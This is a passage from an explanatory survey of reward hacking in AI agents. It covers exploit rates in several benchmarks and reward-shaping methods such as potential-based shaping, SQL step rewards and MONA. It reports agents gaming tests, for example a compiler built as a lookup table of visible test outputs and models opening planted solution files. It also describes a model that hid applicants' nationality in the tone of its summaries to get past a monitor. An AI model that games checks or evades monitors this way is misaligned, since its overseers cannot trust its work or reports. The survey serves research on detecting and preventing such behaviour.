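Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, but a program can fail held-out tests simply because the agent built it badly. Almost every visible score is close to 100%, so the gap is roughly the share of held-out tests that the program fails.

The paper's own inspection of the programs suggests that deliberate exploitation does not explain most of the gap. The programs fell into four categories: genuine solutions, programs whose features work only in isolation, programs that miss edge cases, and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare, and the most common failure, especially among weaker models, was features that work only in isolation.

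At one end of this range, an agent on the C compiler task ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. At the other end, an agent on the SQL task wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns a join had produced. Its program passed every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say that the second agent was not deliberately hacking. Like the query that counted returned items by order date, its program was an honest attempt that scored higher than it deserved.

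A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision gives some idea of how large the gap can be without exploitation. Nobody had tuned the 186,000-line compiler to the tests in *SpecBench*. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected; the tests used during its development contained only valid programs. Autonomous agents on the same task had a median gap of 55 points. The difference of about 40 points is not a measure of exploitation either, because the supervised compiler was far more thorough.

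Adding visible tests helps show whether agents fail to combine features because the visible tests don't cover combinations or because the agents can't build them. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, so these agents could evidently build the combinations once visible tests covered them. However, the SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so this improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents found those combinations too hard.

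Length can also mean how long an agent keeps searching for a solution. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents repeatedly revised code for graphics processors. The visible score measured how fast one piece of code ran in isolation, and the hidden score measured how fast a full model trained when it used that code. After 10 revisions, the share of tasks where the visible score improved was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share where the hidden score improved. After 100 revisions, the gap was 57.8 points.

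The lookup-table compiler shows one way this can happen. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests, but the search program kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher. A long search produces more candidates, and selecting by the proxy can favour an exploit even if the agent rarely writes one.

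### Harder games with the same shortcuts

Researchers can change a game's difficulty without changing the shortcuts available to agents. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave agents text games and a small simulated file system. The file system contained a file with the solution and a copy of the game's source code with a planted bug. A program records whenever an agent reads the solution file or uses the bug, so counting these exploits doesn't require a human or AI judge.

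The researchers set five levels of difficulty in three games. They made Wordle, a word-guessing game, harder by cutting the allowed guesses from six to two. They raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and the number of random moves that scramble a sliding-tile puzzle from five to 50. Five models played ten games at each level. For most models and games, the exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty.

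The games provide better evidence than the hard variants of the Reward Hacking Benchmark, because the planted shortcuts stayed the same as difficulty changed. The games also become harder in different ways. Tower of Hanoi requires at least 127 moves with seven disks, compared with seven moves with three disks, but each move follows a simple known rule, so the task mainly becomes longer. Cutting Wordle from six guesses to two makes the game shorter and lowers the chance of winning honestly. In one recorded two-guess game, where length could not have caused the exploit, the model noted the limit, found the bug in the source code and then opened a file containing the answer.

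Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the shortcut by placing the Wordle solution at six levels of concealment, from a file whose location the prompt revealed to an encrypted file deep among decoys. Exploit rates fell as concealment increased. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time when the prompt revealed its location and never at any higher level. The rate therefore depends on how hard the shortcut is as well as how hard the honest work is, as the opening calculation would predict.

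A result by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues only appears to conflict with this. In their tests of 2025-era models, easy programming problems were among the settings with the highest exploit rates. But each problem had one unit test altered to require a wrong output, so no honest program could pass all the tests. To pass them all, a model had to solve the real problem and then add a special case for the faulty test. That takes less work when the problem is easy, so in this setup greater difficulty made the exploit harder.

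Playing several games in a row also raises the rate of exploitation. In a separate experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle while remembering the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the solution file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". A simpler explanation is that finding the file takes effort and reopening it takes almost none. Runs also differ in how willing the model is to exploit, so a model that has exploited once is more likely to be in a run where it is willing to do so again. Under either explanation, an agent with memory can reuse one discovery across a long series of similar tasks.

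The researchers acknowledge that these rates may include agents that opened the solution file out of curiosity. The prompt tells the agent that it may use the file system, and the standard prompt doesn't forbid reading particular files. Curiosity is a less plausible explanation when agents return to the file in later games.

### When a shortcut scores higher than honest work can

In the opening calculation, both routes lead to the same reward and differ only in how often they succeed. *BAITBENCH* examines cases in which the shortcut can also score higher than any honest solution. Seven agents wrote programs to make predictions from tables of data and tried to improve their score on a public test set. Each of the three tasks had a different planted shortcut:

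- Overlapping sources: records from the same source, such as one user, appear in both the training and the test data. A program can look up that user's typical value instead of predicting it.
- Near-duplicates: every test record has almost identical copies in the training data, with the same answer.
- No signal: the answers are coin flips, so a program can beat 50% only by luck or by fitting itself to the public test.

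The shortcuts don't work on a hidden test set, so scores inflated by them fall sharply there. Two AI judges compared each run's score with its score on the hidden set and read the record of the run.

| Condition | Share of runs judged as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Overlapping sources | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | 72.5% |
| No signal | 16.3% |
| 100 records | 70.7% |
| 10,000 records | 52.7% |
| 100,000 records | 47.9% |
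| Ordinary prompt | 60.2% |
| Prompt with a validity rule | 54.0% |

The effect of data size fits the idea that exploitation rises when honest work is hard. With 100 records, the first two tasks have 80 training records, which come in groups of four near-copies. This leaves an honest program only 20 distinct examples to learn the effect of 50 features, compared with 2,000 when there are 10,000 records.

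More test data also makes it harder to use the shortcut of trying many programs until one scores well by chance. In the task without a signal, a random guesser's score on a public test of 20 coin flips typically differs from 50% by about 11 percentage points, so an agent that tries many programs will soon find one that looks good. With 2,000 test records, the typical difference is about one point.

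The exploitation rate didn't fall with size for overlapping sources. By design, the features explain about 40% of the variation in the answers, the user explains another 40%, and the rest is noise. Even a perfect honest program therefore leaves 60% of the variation unexplained, while averaging a user's four training values leaves only about 25%. More data doesn't close that gap. It doesn't close the gap for near-duplicates either, yet the rate fell there, so a limit on honest scores is not the whole explanation. Perhaps the column that identifies the user makes the overlap obvious at any size, while an agent has to compare records to notice near-duplicates. The agents' instructions may also have suggested the exploit, since they include a sample log entry that mentions averaging the target by group, though it marks the idea as discarded.

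The low rate for the third task is surprising because honest work can't succeed there. It partly reflects how the judges counted exploitation. Agents often used the test answers to choose between programs, but the judges counted this only if the submitted solution depended on it and its advantage disappeared on the hidden set. The instructions also banned using the test answers, while the ordinary prompt did not warn about overlaps or duplicates. The two judges disagreed most on this task, flagging 11.7% and 21.0% of runs.

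For the other two tasks, the counting rule probably makes the rates too high under the definition used here. It includes programs that reached an inflated score through ordinary optimisation, with no exploit in their code. An agent might fit a flexible model and benefit from the duplicates without realising it. Many agents did realise, since they named the specific shortcut or questioned its validity in 59% of the 681 runs that both judges flagged. The other 41% may include many honest mistakes.

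### Telling agents not to exploit

*BAITBENCH* gave agents an unusually specific validity rule. An improvement did not count if it relied on leakage, duplicates or overlapping sources, and agents were to discard such a solution and report the problem. With this rule, the average exploitation rate fell by only 6.2 points. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 8.9 points, while the other five models showed no clear change.

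In many cases the rule changed only how the agent described its work. Among matched pairs of runs that the judges flagged under both prompts, the share in which the agent openly called its method invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Asking agents to label every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure didn't help either. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, the judges flagged 55.6% without the labels and 56.3% with them.

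Roth and colleagues found that prompt wording had a more consistent effect in their games. They compared prompts that only gave the rules, prompts that told the model to follow them, and prompts that explicitly forbade hacking. Exploit rates fell with each stricter prompt for all five models but did not reach zero. Pressure had less effect than they expected. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning changed the rate only slightly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited less under greater pressure.

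The difference between the two studies may come from how easily an agent can recognise the forbidden act. Opening a file named as the solution is a separate action with no other use in the game. Using near-duplicates can look like ordinary modelling, and an agent that obeys the rule has to give up a better score. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

Another option is to let the agent skip any task it cannot solve. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to do this in the setting with the empty task file, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which invented them in 7% of runs. A similar option worked less well in the programming settings. Forbidding the specific exploit brought the rate of exploitation close to zero in a setting about recording sales, but had only a modest effect in the programming settings. Nishimura-Gasparian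 and colleagues point out that a real designer would seldom know every exploit in advance and so could not write such precise prohibitions.

### Whether stronger models exploit more

The studies seem to disagree about how a model's capability affects exploitation. *SpecBench* found larger gaps for weaker models, as ranked by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, the capable reasoning model o3 had one of the highest exploit rates.

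Most of the conflict arises because the two studies measure different things. Visible scores in *SpecBench* are nearly the same for all models, so a model that builds worse software almost necessarily has a larger gap between its visible and held-out scores. The larger gap shows that weaker models fail more held-out tests, but the inspected programs suggest that most of these failures don't come from exploitation. Thaman counts logged exploits whether or not the final work is correct, so poor work alone does not raise the rate.

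Capability predicts little about how often a model exploits, even in Thaman's data. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of its tasks with an exploit rate of 0%, while o3 completed 87.9% with a rate of 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation is only about 0.26. In the games, where Roth and colleagues compared 12 models, the correlation between winning without hacking and the exploit rate is 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, which won least often. A model's exploit rate can also vary widely between shortcuts. Grok 4.1 Fast read planted solutions in 56.3% of runs but never tampered with its opponent's prompt.

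Training a model to reason raises its exploit rate more than giving it more room to reason. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the exploit rate rose by 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger on programming tasks than on other tasks. Such training also makes models more capable, so these comparisons do not fully separate the effect of ability from that of a tendency to exploit. Giving the same model more room to reason raised its rate only slightly on average, and the rate fell in at least one setting for every model tested.

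Weak models can also have low exploitation rates because they often fail to do the work. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in *BAITBENCH*, at 20.8%, but more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. In the runs that did, the rate was 46.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always did the work and had the highest rate, at 76.1%. In other settings, larger models exploit less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, reports that the rate fell with size but was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model under the most favourable conditions.

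The opening calculation shows why greater capability can either raise or lower the number of steps at which a shortcut becomes the better choice. If a stronger model completes each honest step with probability 0.99 instead of 0.97, a shortcut that works 60% of the time becomes the better choice only after about 51 steps, up from 17. But the stronger model may also be better at shortcuts. If its shortcut works 90% of the time, the threshold falls to about 11 steps, so the shortcut is the better choice even on the 12-step task.

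## How reward is divided among the steps

A longer task gives the designer more choices about where to put the reward. Outcome rewards and step rewards fail in different ways.

An outcome reward does not constrain the intermediate steps, so GRPO reinforces the wasted steps in a successful attempt along with the useful ones. A step reward can discourage wasted steps, but an agent may be able to collect it repeatedly without finishing the task.

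### A loop that earns more than the answer

Suppose the retailer's agent has 20 turns, and the last one is for the submission. To encourage progress, a program scores each trial query from 0 to 1 by how closely its result matches the gold result. Each time the score rises, the agent earns a reward equal to the increase, and it earns 1 more for a correct submission. The gold result is "Leeds", and a query that returns Leeds along with an unwanted count of items scores 0.4.

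| What the agent does | Step reward | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the 0.4 query, removes the count, tests again and submits | 0.4 + 0.6 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Alternates between the 0.4 query and one that scores 0, then submits a wrong query | 10 × 0.4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Alternates in the same way, then submits the right query | 10 × 0.4 | 1 | 5.0 |

The second agent needs only one more edit to reach the right answer, but it earns twice as much by not making that edit. Raising the reward for a correct submission from 1 to 4 would make the honest route earn more than the second agent's loop. The third agent would still earn more than the honest one, because it collects the rewards for both the loop and the correct answer. A coupled reward, which rewards the steps only if the final result is correct, has the same limitation.

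### Potential-based shaping

The agent gains reward from the loop because each rise adds reward and no fall subtracts any. Potential-based shaping subtracts reward for the falls too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Ng, Harada and Russell developed this method in 1999 by asking which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

The designer first chooses a potential Φ(s), a fixed score for every state s. It could be the score of the latest trial query, or a measure of coverage. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

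F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over three steps are

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. For T steps and any discount factor, it becomes

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summing from t = 0 to T − 1.

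Every attempt at a task begins in the same state, so the starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them. If the designer also sets the potential of every final state to 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The shaping then changes every policy's value by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best.

In the example, the looping agent now loses 0.4 each time it returns to the bad query and its remaining 0.4 when it submits, so its total is 0. The honest agent gains 0.4 and 0.6, loses 1.0 when it submits, and receives 1 for the correct answer, for a total of 1.

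Shaping therefore helps because of when the reward arrives. An agent that improves its query receives 0.6 immediately, which helps a training method that credits each step with the rewards that follow it. It doesn't help a version of GRPO that adds up each trajectory's reward before comparing attempts, because shaping adds the same constant to every total and GRPO removes it by subtracting the average.

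The cancellation is exact, and several common adjustments to a reward break it:

- **Final states with potential.** Suppose the agent keeps its potential at the end. Then an agent that tests the right query and submits a wrong one earns 1.0, as much as an agent that submits the right query untested. The final potential also has to be 0 when the agent runs out of turns.
- **Mismatched discounting.** Suppose training uses γ = 0.9 but the designer pays the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A rise of 0.4 followed by an equal fall then counts as 0.4 − 0.36, a profit of 0.04 per loop.
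- **Clipping.** Designers often limit the size of each reward to keep training stable. With a limit of 0.4 in either direction, an agent can climb from 0 to 0.4 to 1.0, earning 0.4 each time, and then drop to 0 for a loss of only 0.4. Each loop earns 0.4.
- **Caps on the total.** If the agent can accumulate at most 0.5 in step rewards but still has to give back 1.0 at the end, testing the right query costs it 0.5. It would do better to submit without testing.
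- **Group normalisation.** GRPO's method for step rewards subtracts the group's mean from every step. Suppose the agent starts with a half-right query whose potential is 0.5, and attempts average ten steps. The extra rewards sum to −0.5 per attempt, or −0.05 per step. After the subtraction, a step that changes nothing is worth +0.05, so longer attempts score better just because they are longer.

Even an exact implementation prevents only the exploits that the step rewards would add. The query that prints "Leeds" already earns the full outcome reward without shaping, and adding shaping does not remove that advantage.

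### Tasks that depend on what came before

The potential can use only what the state records. The same is true of any Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on the history. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may pick any of four directions but should always move in the one it picked. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others.

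Suppose, for example, that an agent working with a database should count the returned items twice, once with method A and once with method B, in either order. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for using each method on the first turn, and a₂ and b₂ the rewards on the second. The two acceptable sequences earn a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂, while repeating a method earns a₁ + a₂ or b₁ + b₂. Each pair of totals adds up to a₁ + b₁ + a₂ + b₂, so if both acceptable sequences earn the highest possible reward, both repetitions must earn it too. An agent that finds repetition easier can then skip the cross-check without losing any reward.

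Recording the first method in the state solves the problem. The second turn now begins in one of two states, "used A" or "used B", and the designer can give a reward of 1 for choosing the other method. Both acceptable sequences earn 1, and both repetitions earn 0.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The check is efficient because it uses a linear program, which either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

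They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. If an agent trains on many databases, a step reward that a designer has checked on one may therefore need changing for the next.

These proofs cover finite, fully described environments and deterministic policies. A language-model agent usually has access to its whole history, and a program can score the whole trajectory, so the limit applies mainly to step rewards that depend only on the current step. The number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length, so in practice a designer can't record everything and has to keep the record short.

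### Rewarding one stage at a time

One such record is the number of the current step, which *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses to train robot policies in simulation. One AI model splits a task into ordered steps and writes a separate reward for each. A second model, the gate, judges from camera images whether the current step is complete. When the gate accepts a step, the step number increases by one, the robot receives a one-time bonus, and the next step's reward replaces the old one.

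During step i, the robot earns

Dᵢ = sᵢ · clip(γᵢφᵢ(now) − φᵢ(before)) + Mᵢ,

where φᵢ measures progress within the step, sᵢ is a scale factor, and Mᵢ rewards a condition that has to hold throughout, such as keeping a grasp. The first term is a potential difference, but the clipping, Mᵢ and the bonuses all break the telescoping sum. The gate provides a different kind of protection. Once the robot has moved on to lifting a cup, it can no longer earn anything for reaching towards it, so it cannot profit by going back. Loops within a step remain possible. If Mᵢ is positive, for instance, the robot can keep earning it by holding the cup and never moving on.

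The researchers compared the gated reward with a control in which all step rewards were active at once. They also varied whether the policy received the step index as input. The success rates are averages over three groups of simulated tasks.

| Reward | Policy sees the step index | Policy does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 67.8% | 46.9% |
| All steps at once | 42.8% | 40.2% |

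Gating helped much more when the policy could observe the index. This fits the argument about Markov reward that the same observation and action can receive different rewards if the reward depends on a stage the policy can't observe. On one of the three groups, the gated reward did worse than the control when the index was hidden. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gating, because the control also lacked the bonuses.

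A gate is itself a proxy, and wrongly accepting an incomplete step does much more harm than wrongly rejecting a complete one. When Zhang and colleagues made a simulated gate wrongly accept 30% of incomplete steps, success fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. When the gate wrongly rejected 30% of complete steps, success fell to 66.0%. A robot can try again after a wrong rejection, but a wrong acceptance gives it the bonus and switches it to a reward for work it isn't ready to do.

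Running the gate more often can therefore make training worse. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an incomplete step, 20 checks have a 64% chance of accepting it at least once. In one group of tasks, the success rate was 12.7% when the gate ran every 16 time steps and 31.4% when it ran every 128.

The robots sometimes need to return to an earlier step, for example after dropping an object. In four tests where the researchers disturbed the scene, policies recovered 76.0% of the time if the gate could lower the step index, and 1.5% of the time if it couldn't. The policies were no longer learning in these tests, so lowering the index had no effect on reward. During training, if lowering the index made the bonus available again, it would recreate the original loop, because a robot could drop the object on purpose and earn the bonus again for picking it up.

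These experiments measured success at the intended task but did not count exploits, so they cannot show whether gating made the robots exploit less or just learn faster.

### Penalising a fall more than rewarding a rise

Two methods from 2026 apply step credit to database agents. The first, from *SQL-ASTRA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), addresses the loop in the opening example. The paper warns that agents can learn to exploit step rewards by deliberately alternating between better and worse queries.

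Their method scores every query that the agent runs. A perfect match with the gold result scores 1. Otherwise the score is

R = 0.8 × M² / (N_G × N_P),

where N_G and N_P are the numbers of columns in the gold result and the agent's result, and M is the number of gold columns whose set of values also appears as a column in the agent's result. The query that returns Leeds with an unwanted count has one matching column out of two, so it scores 0.8 × 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.4. The factor of 0.8 keeps a result with the right columns but wrongly combined rows below a perfect match.

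The method then combines the scores into a single reward for the trajectory by adding each rise and subtracting 1.5 times each fall. Moving from 0 to 0.4 and back therefore lowers the reward by 0.2. The looping agent's score in the opening example rises ten times and falls nine times, so its reward is 4.0 − 5.4 = −1.4.

This goes further than potential-based shaping, under which a loop neither gains nor loses reward. It also changes which behaviour scores best. Li and colleagues list the rewards for short sequences of right and wrong queries. One right query earns 1.00, a wrong query followed by a right one earns 0.90, and two right queries earn 0.70. An agent that knows its first query is right earns the most by stopping. But an agent that will run two queries anyway earns more if it gets the first one wrong, so the reward discourages running a second correct query as a check. It may also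 discourage useful exploration, because inspecting another table after a good draft looks like a drop in quality.

Li and colleagues support the design with Lyapunov theory, which engineers use to show that a system settles because an energy-like quantity keeps decreasing. In an earlier version of *SQL-ASTRA* (2026), they claimed to prove that the trained policy would be free of loops. In the published version, they present the theory only as motivation and acknowledge that real training may not reduce the error at every update.

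### Crediting each query separately

The second method, by Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Every Step Counts*, is FineStep, which keeps a separate value for each step. An invalid or repeated query earns 0. Any other query earns

r = 1 + (share of the values in the gold result that also appear in the query's result).

The method then works backwards, replacing each step's reward with the average of that reward and the value of the next step. Because it averages instead of adding, no step can be worth more than 2, however long the trajectory. A loop therefore cannot keep increasing the total the way it does in the opening example.

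FineStep normalises the step values across all attempts at the question and does the same for the outcome reward, which it discounts slightly for earlier steps. The advantage of each step before the final answer is the average of the two. A useless query in a successful trajectory might have an outcome advantage of +1 and a step advantage of −1.5. The average is −0.25, so training makes the query less likely, whereas GRPO would have reinforced it.

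This works only if useless queries earn a low step reward. In the retailer's database, a query that lists every city in the customers table is sure to include Leeds, so it earns the maximum of 2 without reading the returns table. Submitting that list as the final answer would not earn the outcome reward, which requires an exact match, but training may still encourage such broad queries as intermediate steps.

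Two alternative step rewards penalised the extra values, which made them harder to satisfy without progress, but they also produced less accurate agents. In a model with 8 billion parameters, both gave about 66.9% accuracy on BIRD, a standard set of database questions, compared with 68.1% for the original reward. Dai and colleagues explain that good intermediate queries often return more than the final answer needs, so penalising extra values discourages exploration.

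Both papers removed parts of their methods one at a time. The accuracies below are also for BIRD and are comparable only within each method, because the two methods use different models and different ways of choosing an answer.

| Method | Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Full method | 64.2% |
| | Falls count the same as rises | 60.1% |
| | Each step uses its own reward, without group normalisation | 61.3% |
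| | Column matching without the trajectory reward | 62.5% |
| Dai and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Full method | 68.5% |
| | No zero score for invalid or repeated queries | 67.4% |
| | No reward for matching values | 67.2% |
| | Outcome advantage only | 66.0% |
| | Step advantage only, before the final answer | 67.4% |

The second row is the most relevant to exploitation. When falls counted the same as rises, Li and colleagues saw the model repeat itself in unnecessary loops. In theory such a loop earns nothing, so the model may have looped because nothing discouraged it. They describe the behaviour but don't report how often it occurred. The third row is weaker evidence that step rewards encourage exploitation, because that version also dropped group normalisation, and either change could have lowered accuracy.

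Dai and colleagues measure invalid and repeated queries, and FineStep had the lowest rate of the methods they compared, at under 2%. That is evidence of tidier trajectories, but an agent can still exploit a reward with valid, distinct queries.

Agents had little opportunity to get stuck in loops in either setting. Li and colleagues allowed at most three tool calls per question, and the FineStep agent made an average of 1.22 when it answered each question once. Both methods improved accuracy, but these experiments give little evidence about what would happen over 20 or 100 turns. *TRUST-SQL* separates credit differently, rewarding exploration separately from the final query.

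### MONA: removing the reward for setting up an exploit

In all these methods, rewards from later steps can still reinforce an early action. This is how an agent learns to explore before answering or to prepare an exploit. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) prevents later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions.

They define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are needed together to get the high return and neither is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such a strategy because it chooses the action at step t to maximise

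rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA keeps only the current step and adds a second term:

rₜ + Aₜ.

Here Aₜ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule, but has to judge the action without seeing what it leads to. In the retailer's database, an overseer might approve of listing the columns of the returns table because the agent will probably need the link to orders. The agent would receive that approval whether or not its final query was correct.

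For a neural network, training works as follows:

1. The agent completes the task as usual, so its policy can still act over many steps.
2. The training program splits the trajectory into episodes of one step each.
3. It adds the approval to each step's own reward, unless that reward already includes it.
4. It updates the model on each step separately, so that no later reward flows back to an earlier action.

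An agent can therefore still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer approves of each step. An early action earns no reward for setting up a later exploit.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, each containing a multi-step exploit. In the first two, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model from 2024 received the same rewards under both methods, which differed only in how they credited those rewards to earlier steps.

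In one experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

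**Judging loan applications.** The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right label every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries instead, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its score dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the swap made no difference.

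In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designer expects one box per episode. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. With MONA, it pushed in one box. When the researchers started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the exploit under MONA. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

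The first two environments have only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve. Results were inconclusive in a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The expected exploit was to take turns winning at very low prices. Agents under ordinary training tried this but never settled on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

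### When the exploit needs more steps

A designer can choose the number of steps, M, over which training counts the reward that follows from an action. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to the full length of the episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning. In Camera Dropbox, increasing M made the agent better at finishing the task but also more likely to block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the length of the exploit by replacing the two solid boxes with four partly see-through ones. Blocking the camera then took one, two or three boxes, depending on the version. When the exploit required more boxes, training could use a longer time horizon without the agent learning the exploit. Enlarging the grid had no such benefit, because it lengthened the honest route as well as the exploit.

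This qualifies the finding that agents exploit more in longer tasks. Extra steps make exploitation more attractive when only the honest work requires them, but if only the exploit does, the designer can choose a horizon that is long enough for the task and too short for the exploit. Designers seldom know how many steps the shortest exploit needs, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend estimating it conservatively. Even then there is no guarantee, since an agent can stumble on the first part of an exploit if that part happens to earn a good reward by itself.

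MONA doesn't help if the exploit takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. MONA also wouldn't stop the model from submitting the query that prints "Leeds", because that is a single action.

### The cost of short-sighted training

MONA makes the agent depend on its overseer's foresight. If approval were a perfect estimate of future reward under the best policy, MONA would find that policy. If approval instead reflects the future reward an expert would get, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can pick the best action at each step. But the agent has no incentive to learn a plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example of a move MONA would probably miss.

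The grid world shows part of this drawback. The agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all without approval. It also needed to look further ahead when approval was very noisy, though some horizons still gave good performance without the exploit. The experiments don't show how much MONA would lose on a long task with a sound reward, because at least some of the extra reward under ordinary training came from an exploit in all three environments. Farquhar and colleagues thought in January 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time and recommended better monitoring first.

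Basing approval on results would reduce this drawback, but it can bring the exploit back. In the loan task, the researchers tried computing approval by passing each summary to a frozen copy of a model and checking whether the copy's decision was correct. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, where the frozen model could pick it up. SQL-ASTRA and FineStep both score a step by running its query and comparing the output with the gold result, so neither would meet MONA's condition that approval be independent of consequences. Their feedback is more accurate than an overseer's guess, but it reinforces any step that produces a good match, including steps that no overseer would understand or endorse.

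*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes up this trade-off. It reproduces the grid world and extends it to learned approval. It treats how to construct approval as an open problem, because the more approval depends on the outcomes the agent achieves, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training may be of limited value, because a model can learn to plan ahead within a task however its trainers assign credit. This objection applies even if approval is independent. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that training itself creates. A model that picked up a tendency to exploit from another part of its training could still carry out a multi-step exploit under MONA.

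## Rewards for the answer to a database query

A database agent's reward depends on some judgement of the query it submits, no matter how the designer credits the intermediate steps. Even methods that score every step, such as SQL-ASTRA, compare each query's result with the gold result, so a flaw in that comparison affects them too.

### From question to reward

The model receives a question and a schema, often with a note that defines a business term, and writes a query q. A program runs q and the gold query q* on the same database D, compares the results and computes the execution reward

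R(q) = 1 if O(q, D) = O(q*, D), and 0 otherwise,

where O(q, D) is the result of running q on D. Designers often add a small reward for a wrong query that at least runs. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, give it 0.1, and *TRUST-SQL* gives it 0.2.

The program also needs a rule for when two results are equal. The usual rule compares them as sets of rows. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) points out two faults in it. The usual rule ignores duplicates, so a query can list the same customer five times and still match a gold query that lists each customer once. It also rejects a query that returns the right columns in a different order. *Think2SQL* uses a rule that counts duplicates and ignores column order.

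Any rule that rewards a query for its answer compares results on one database, but the designer wants a query that would agree with the gold query on every database with the same schema. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) notes that no general procedure can decide whether two queries agree in this way, so designers have to approximate the test.

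### Two wrong queries that pass

Suppose the retailer's database contains only three returns.

| City | Order month | Return month | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | March | March | 3 |
| Leeds | March | March | 2 |
| York | February | March | 1 |

The question is again which city's customers returned the most items in March. The gold query selects the returns made in March and adds up the items, which gives 5 for Leeds and 1 for York. One wrong query selects by order month instead of return month. Another uses the right month but counts returns instead of items. Both give Leeds as the answer and earn the full reward.

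Now suppose a tester raises the number of items in York's return from 1 to 6.

| Query | Original data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Gold query | Leeds (5 to 1) | York (6 to 5) |
| Selects by order month | Leeds (5 to 0) | Leeds (5 to 0) |
| Counts returns, not items | Leeds (2 to 1) | Leeds (2 to 1) |
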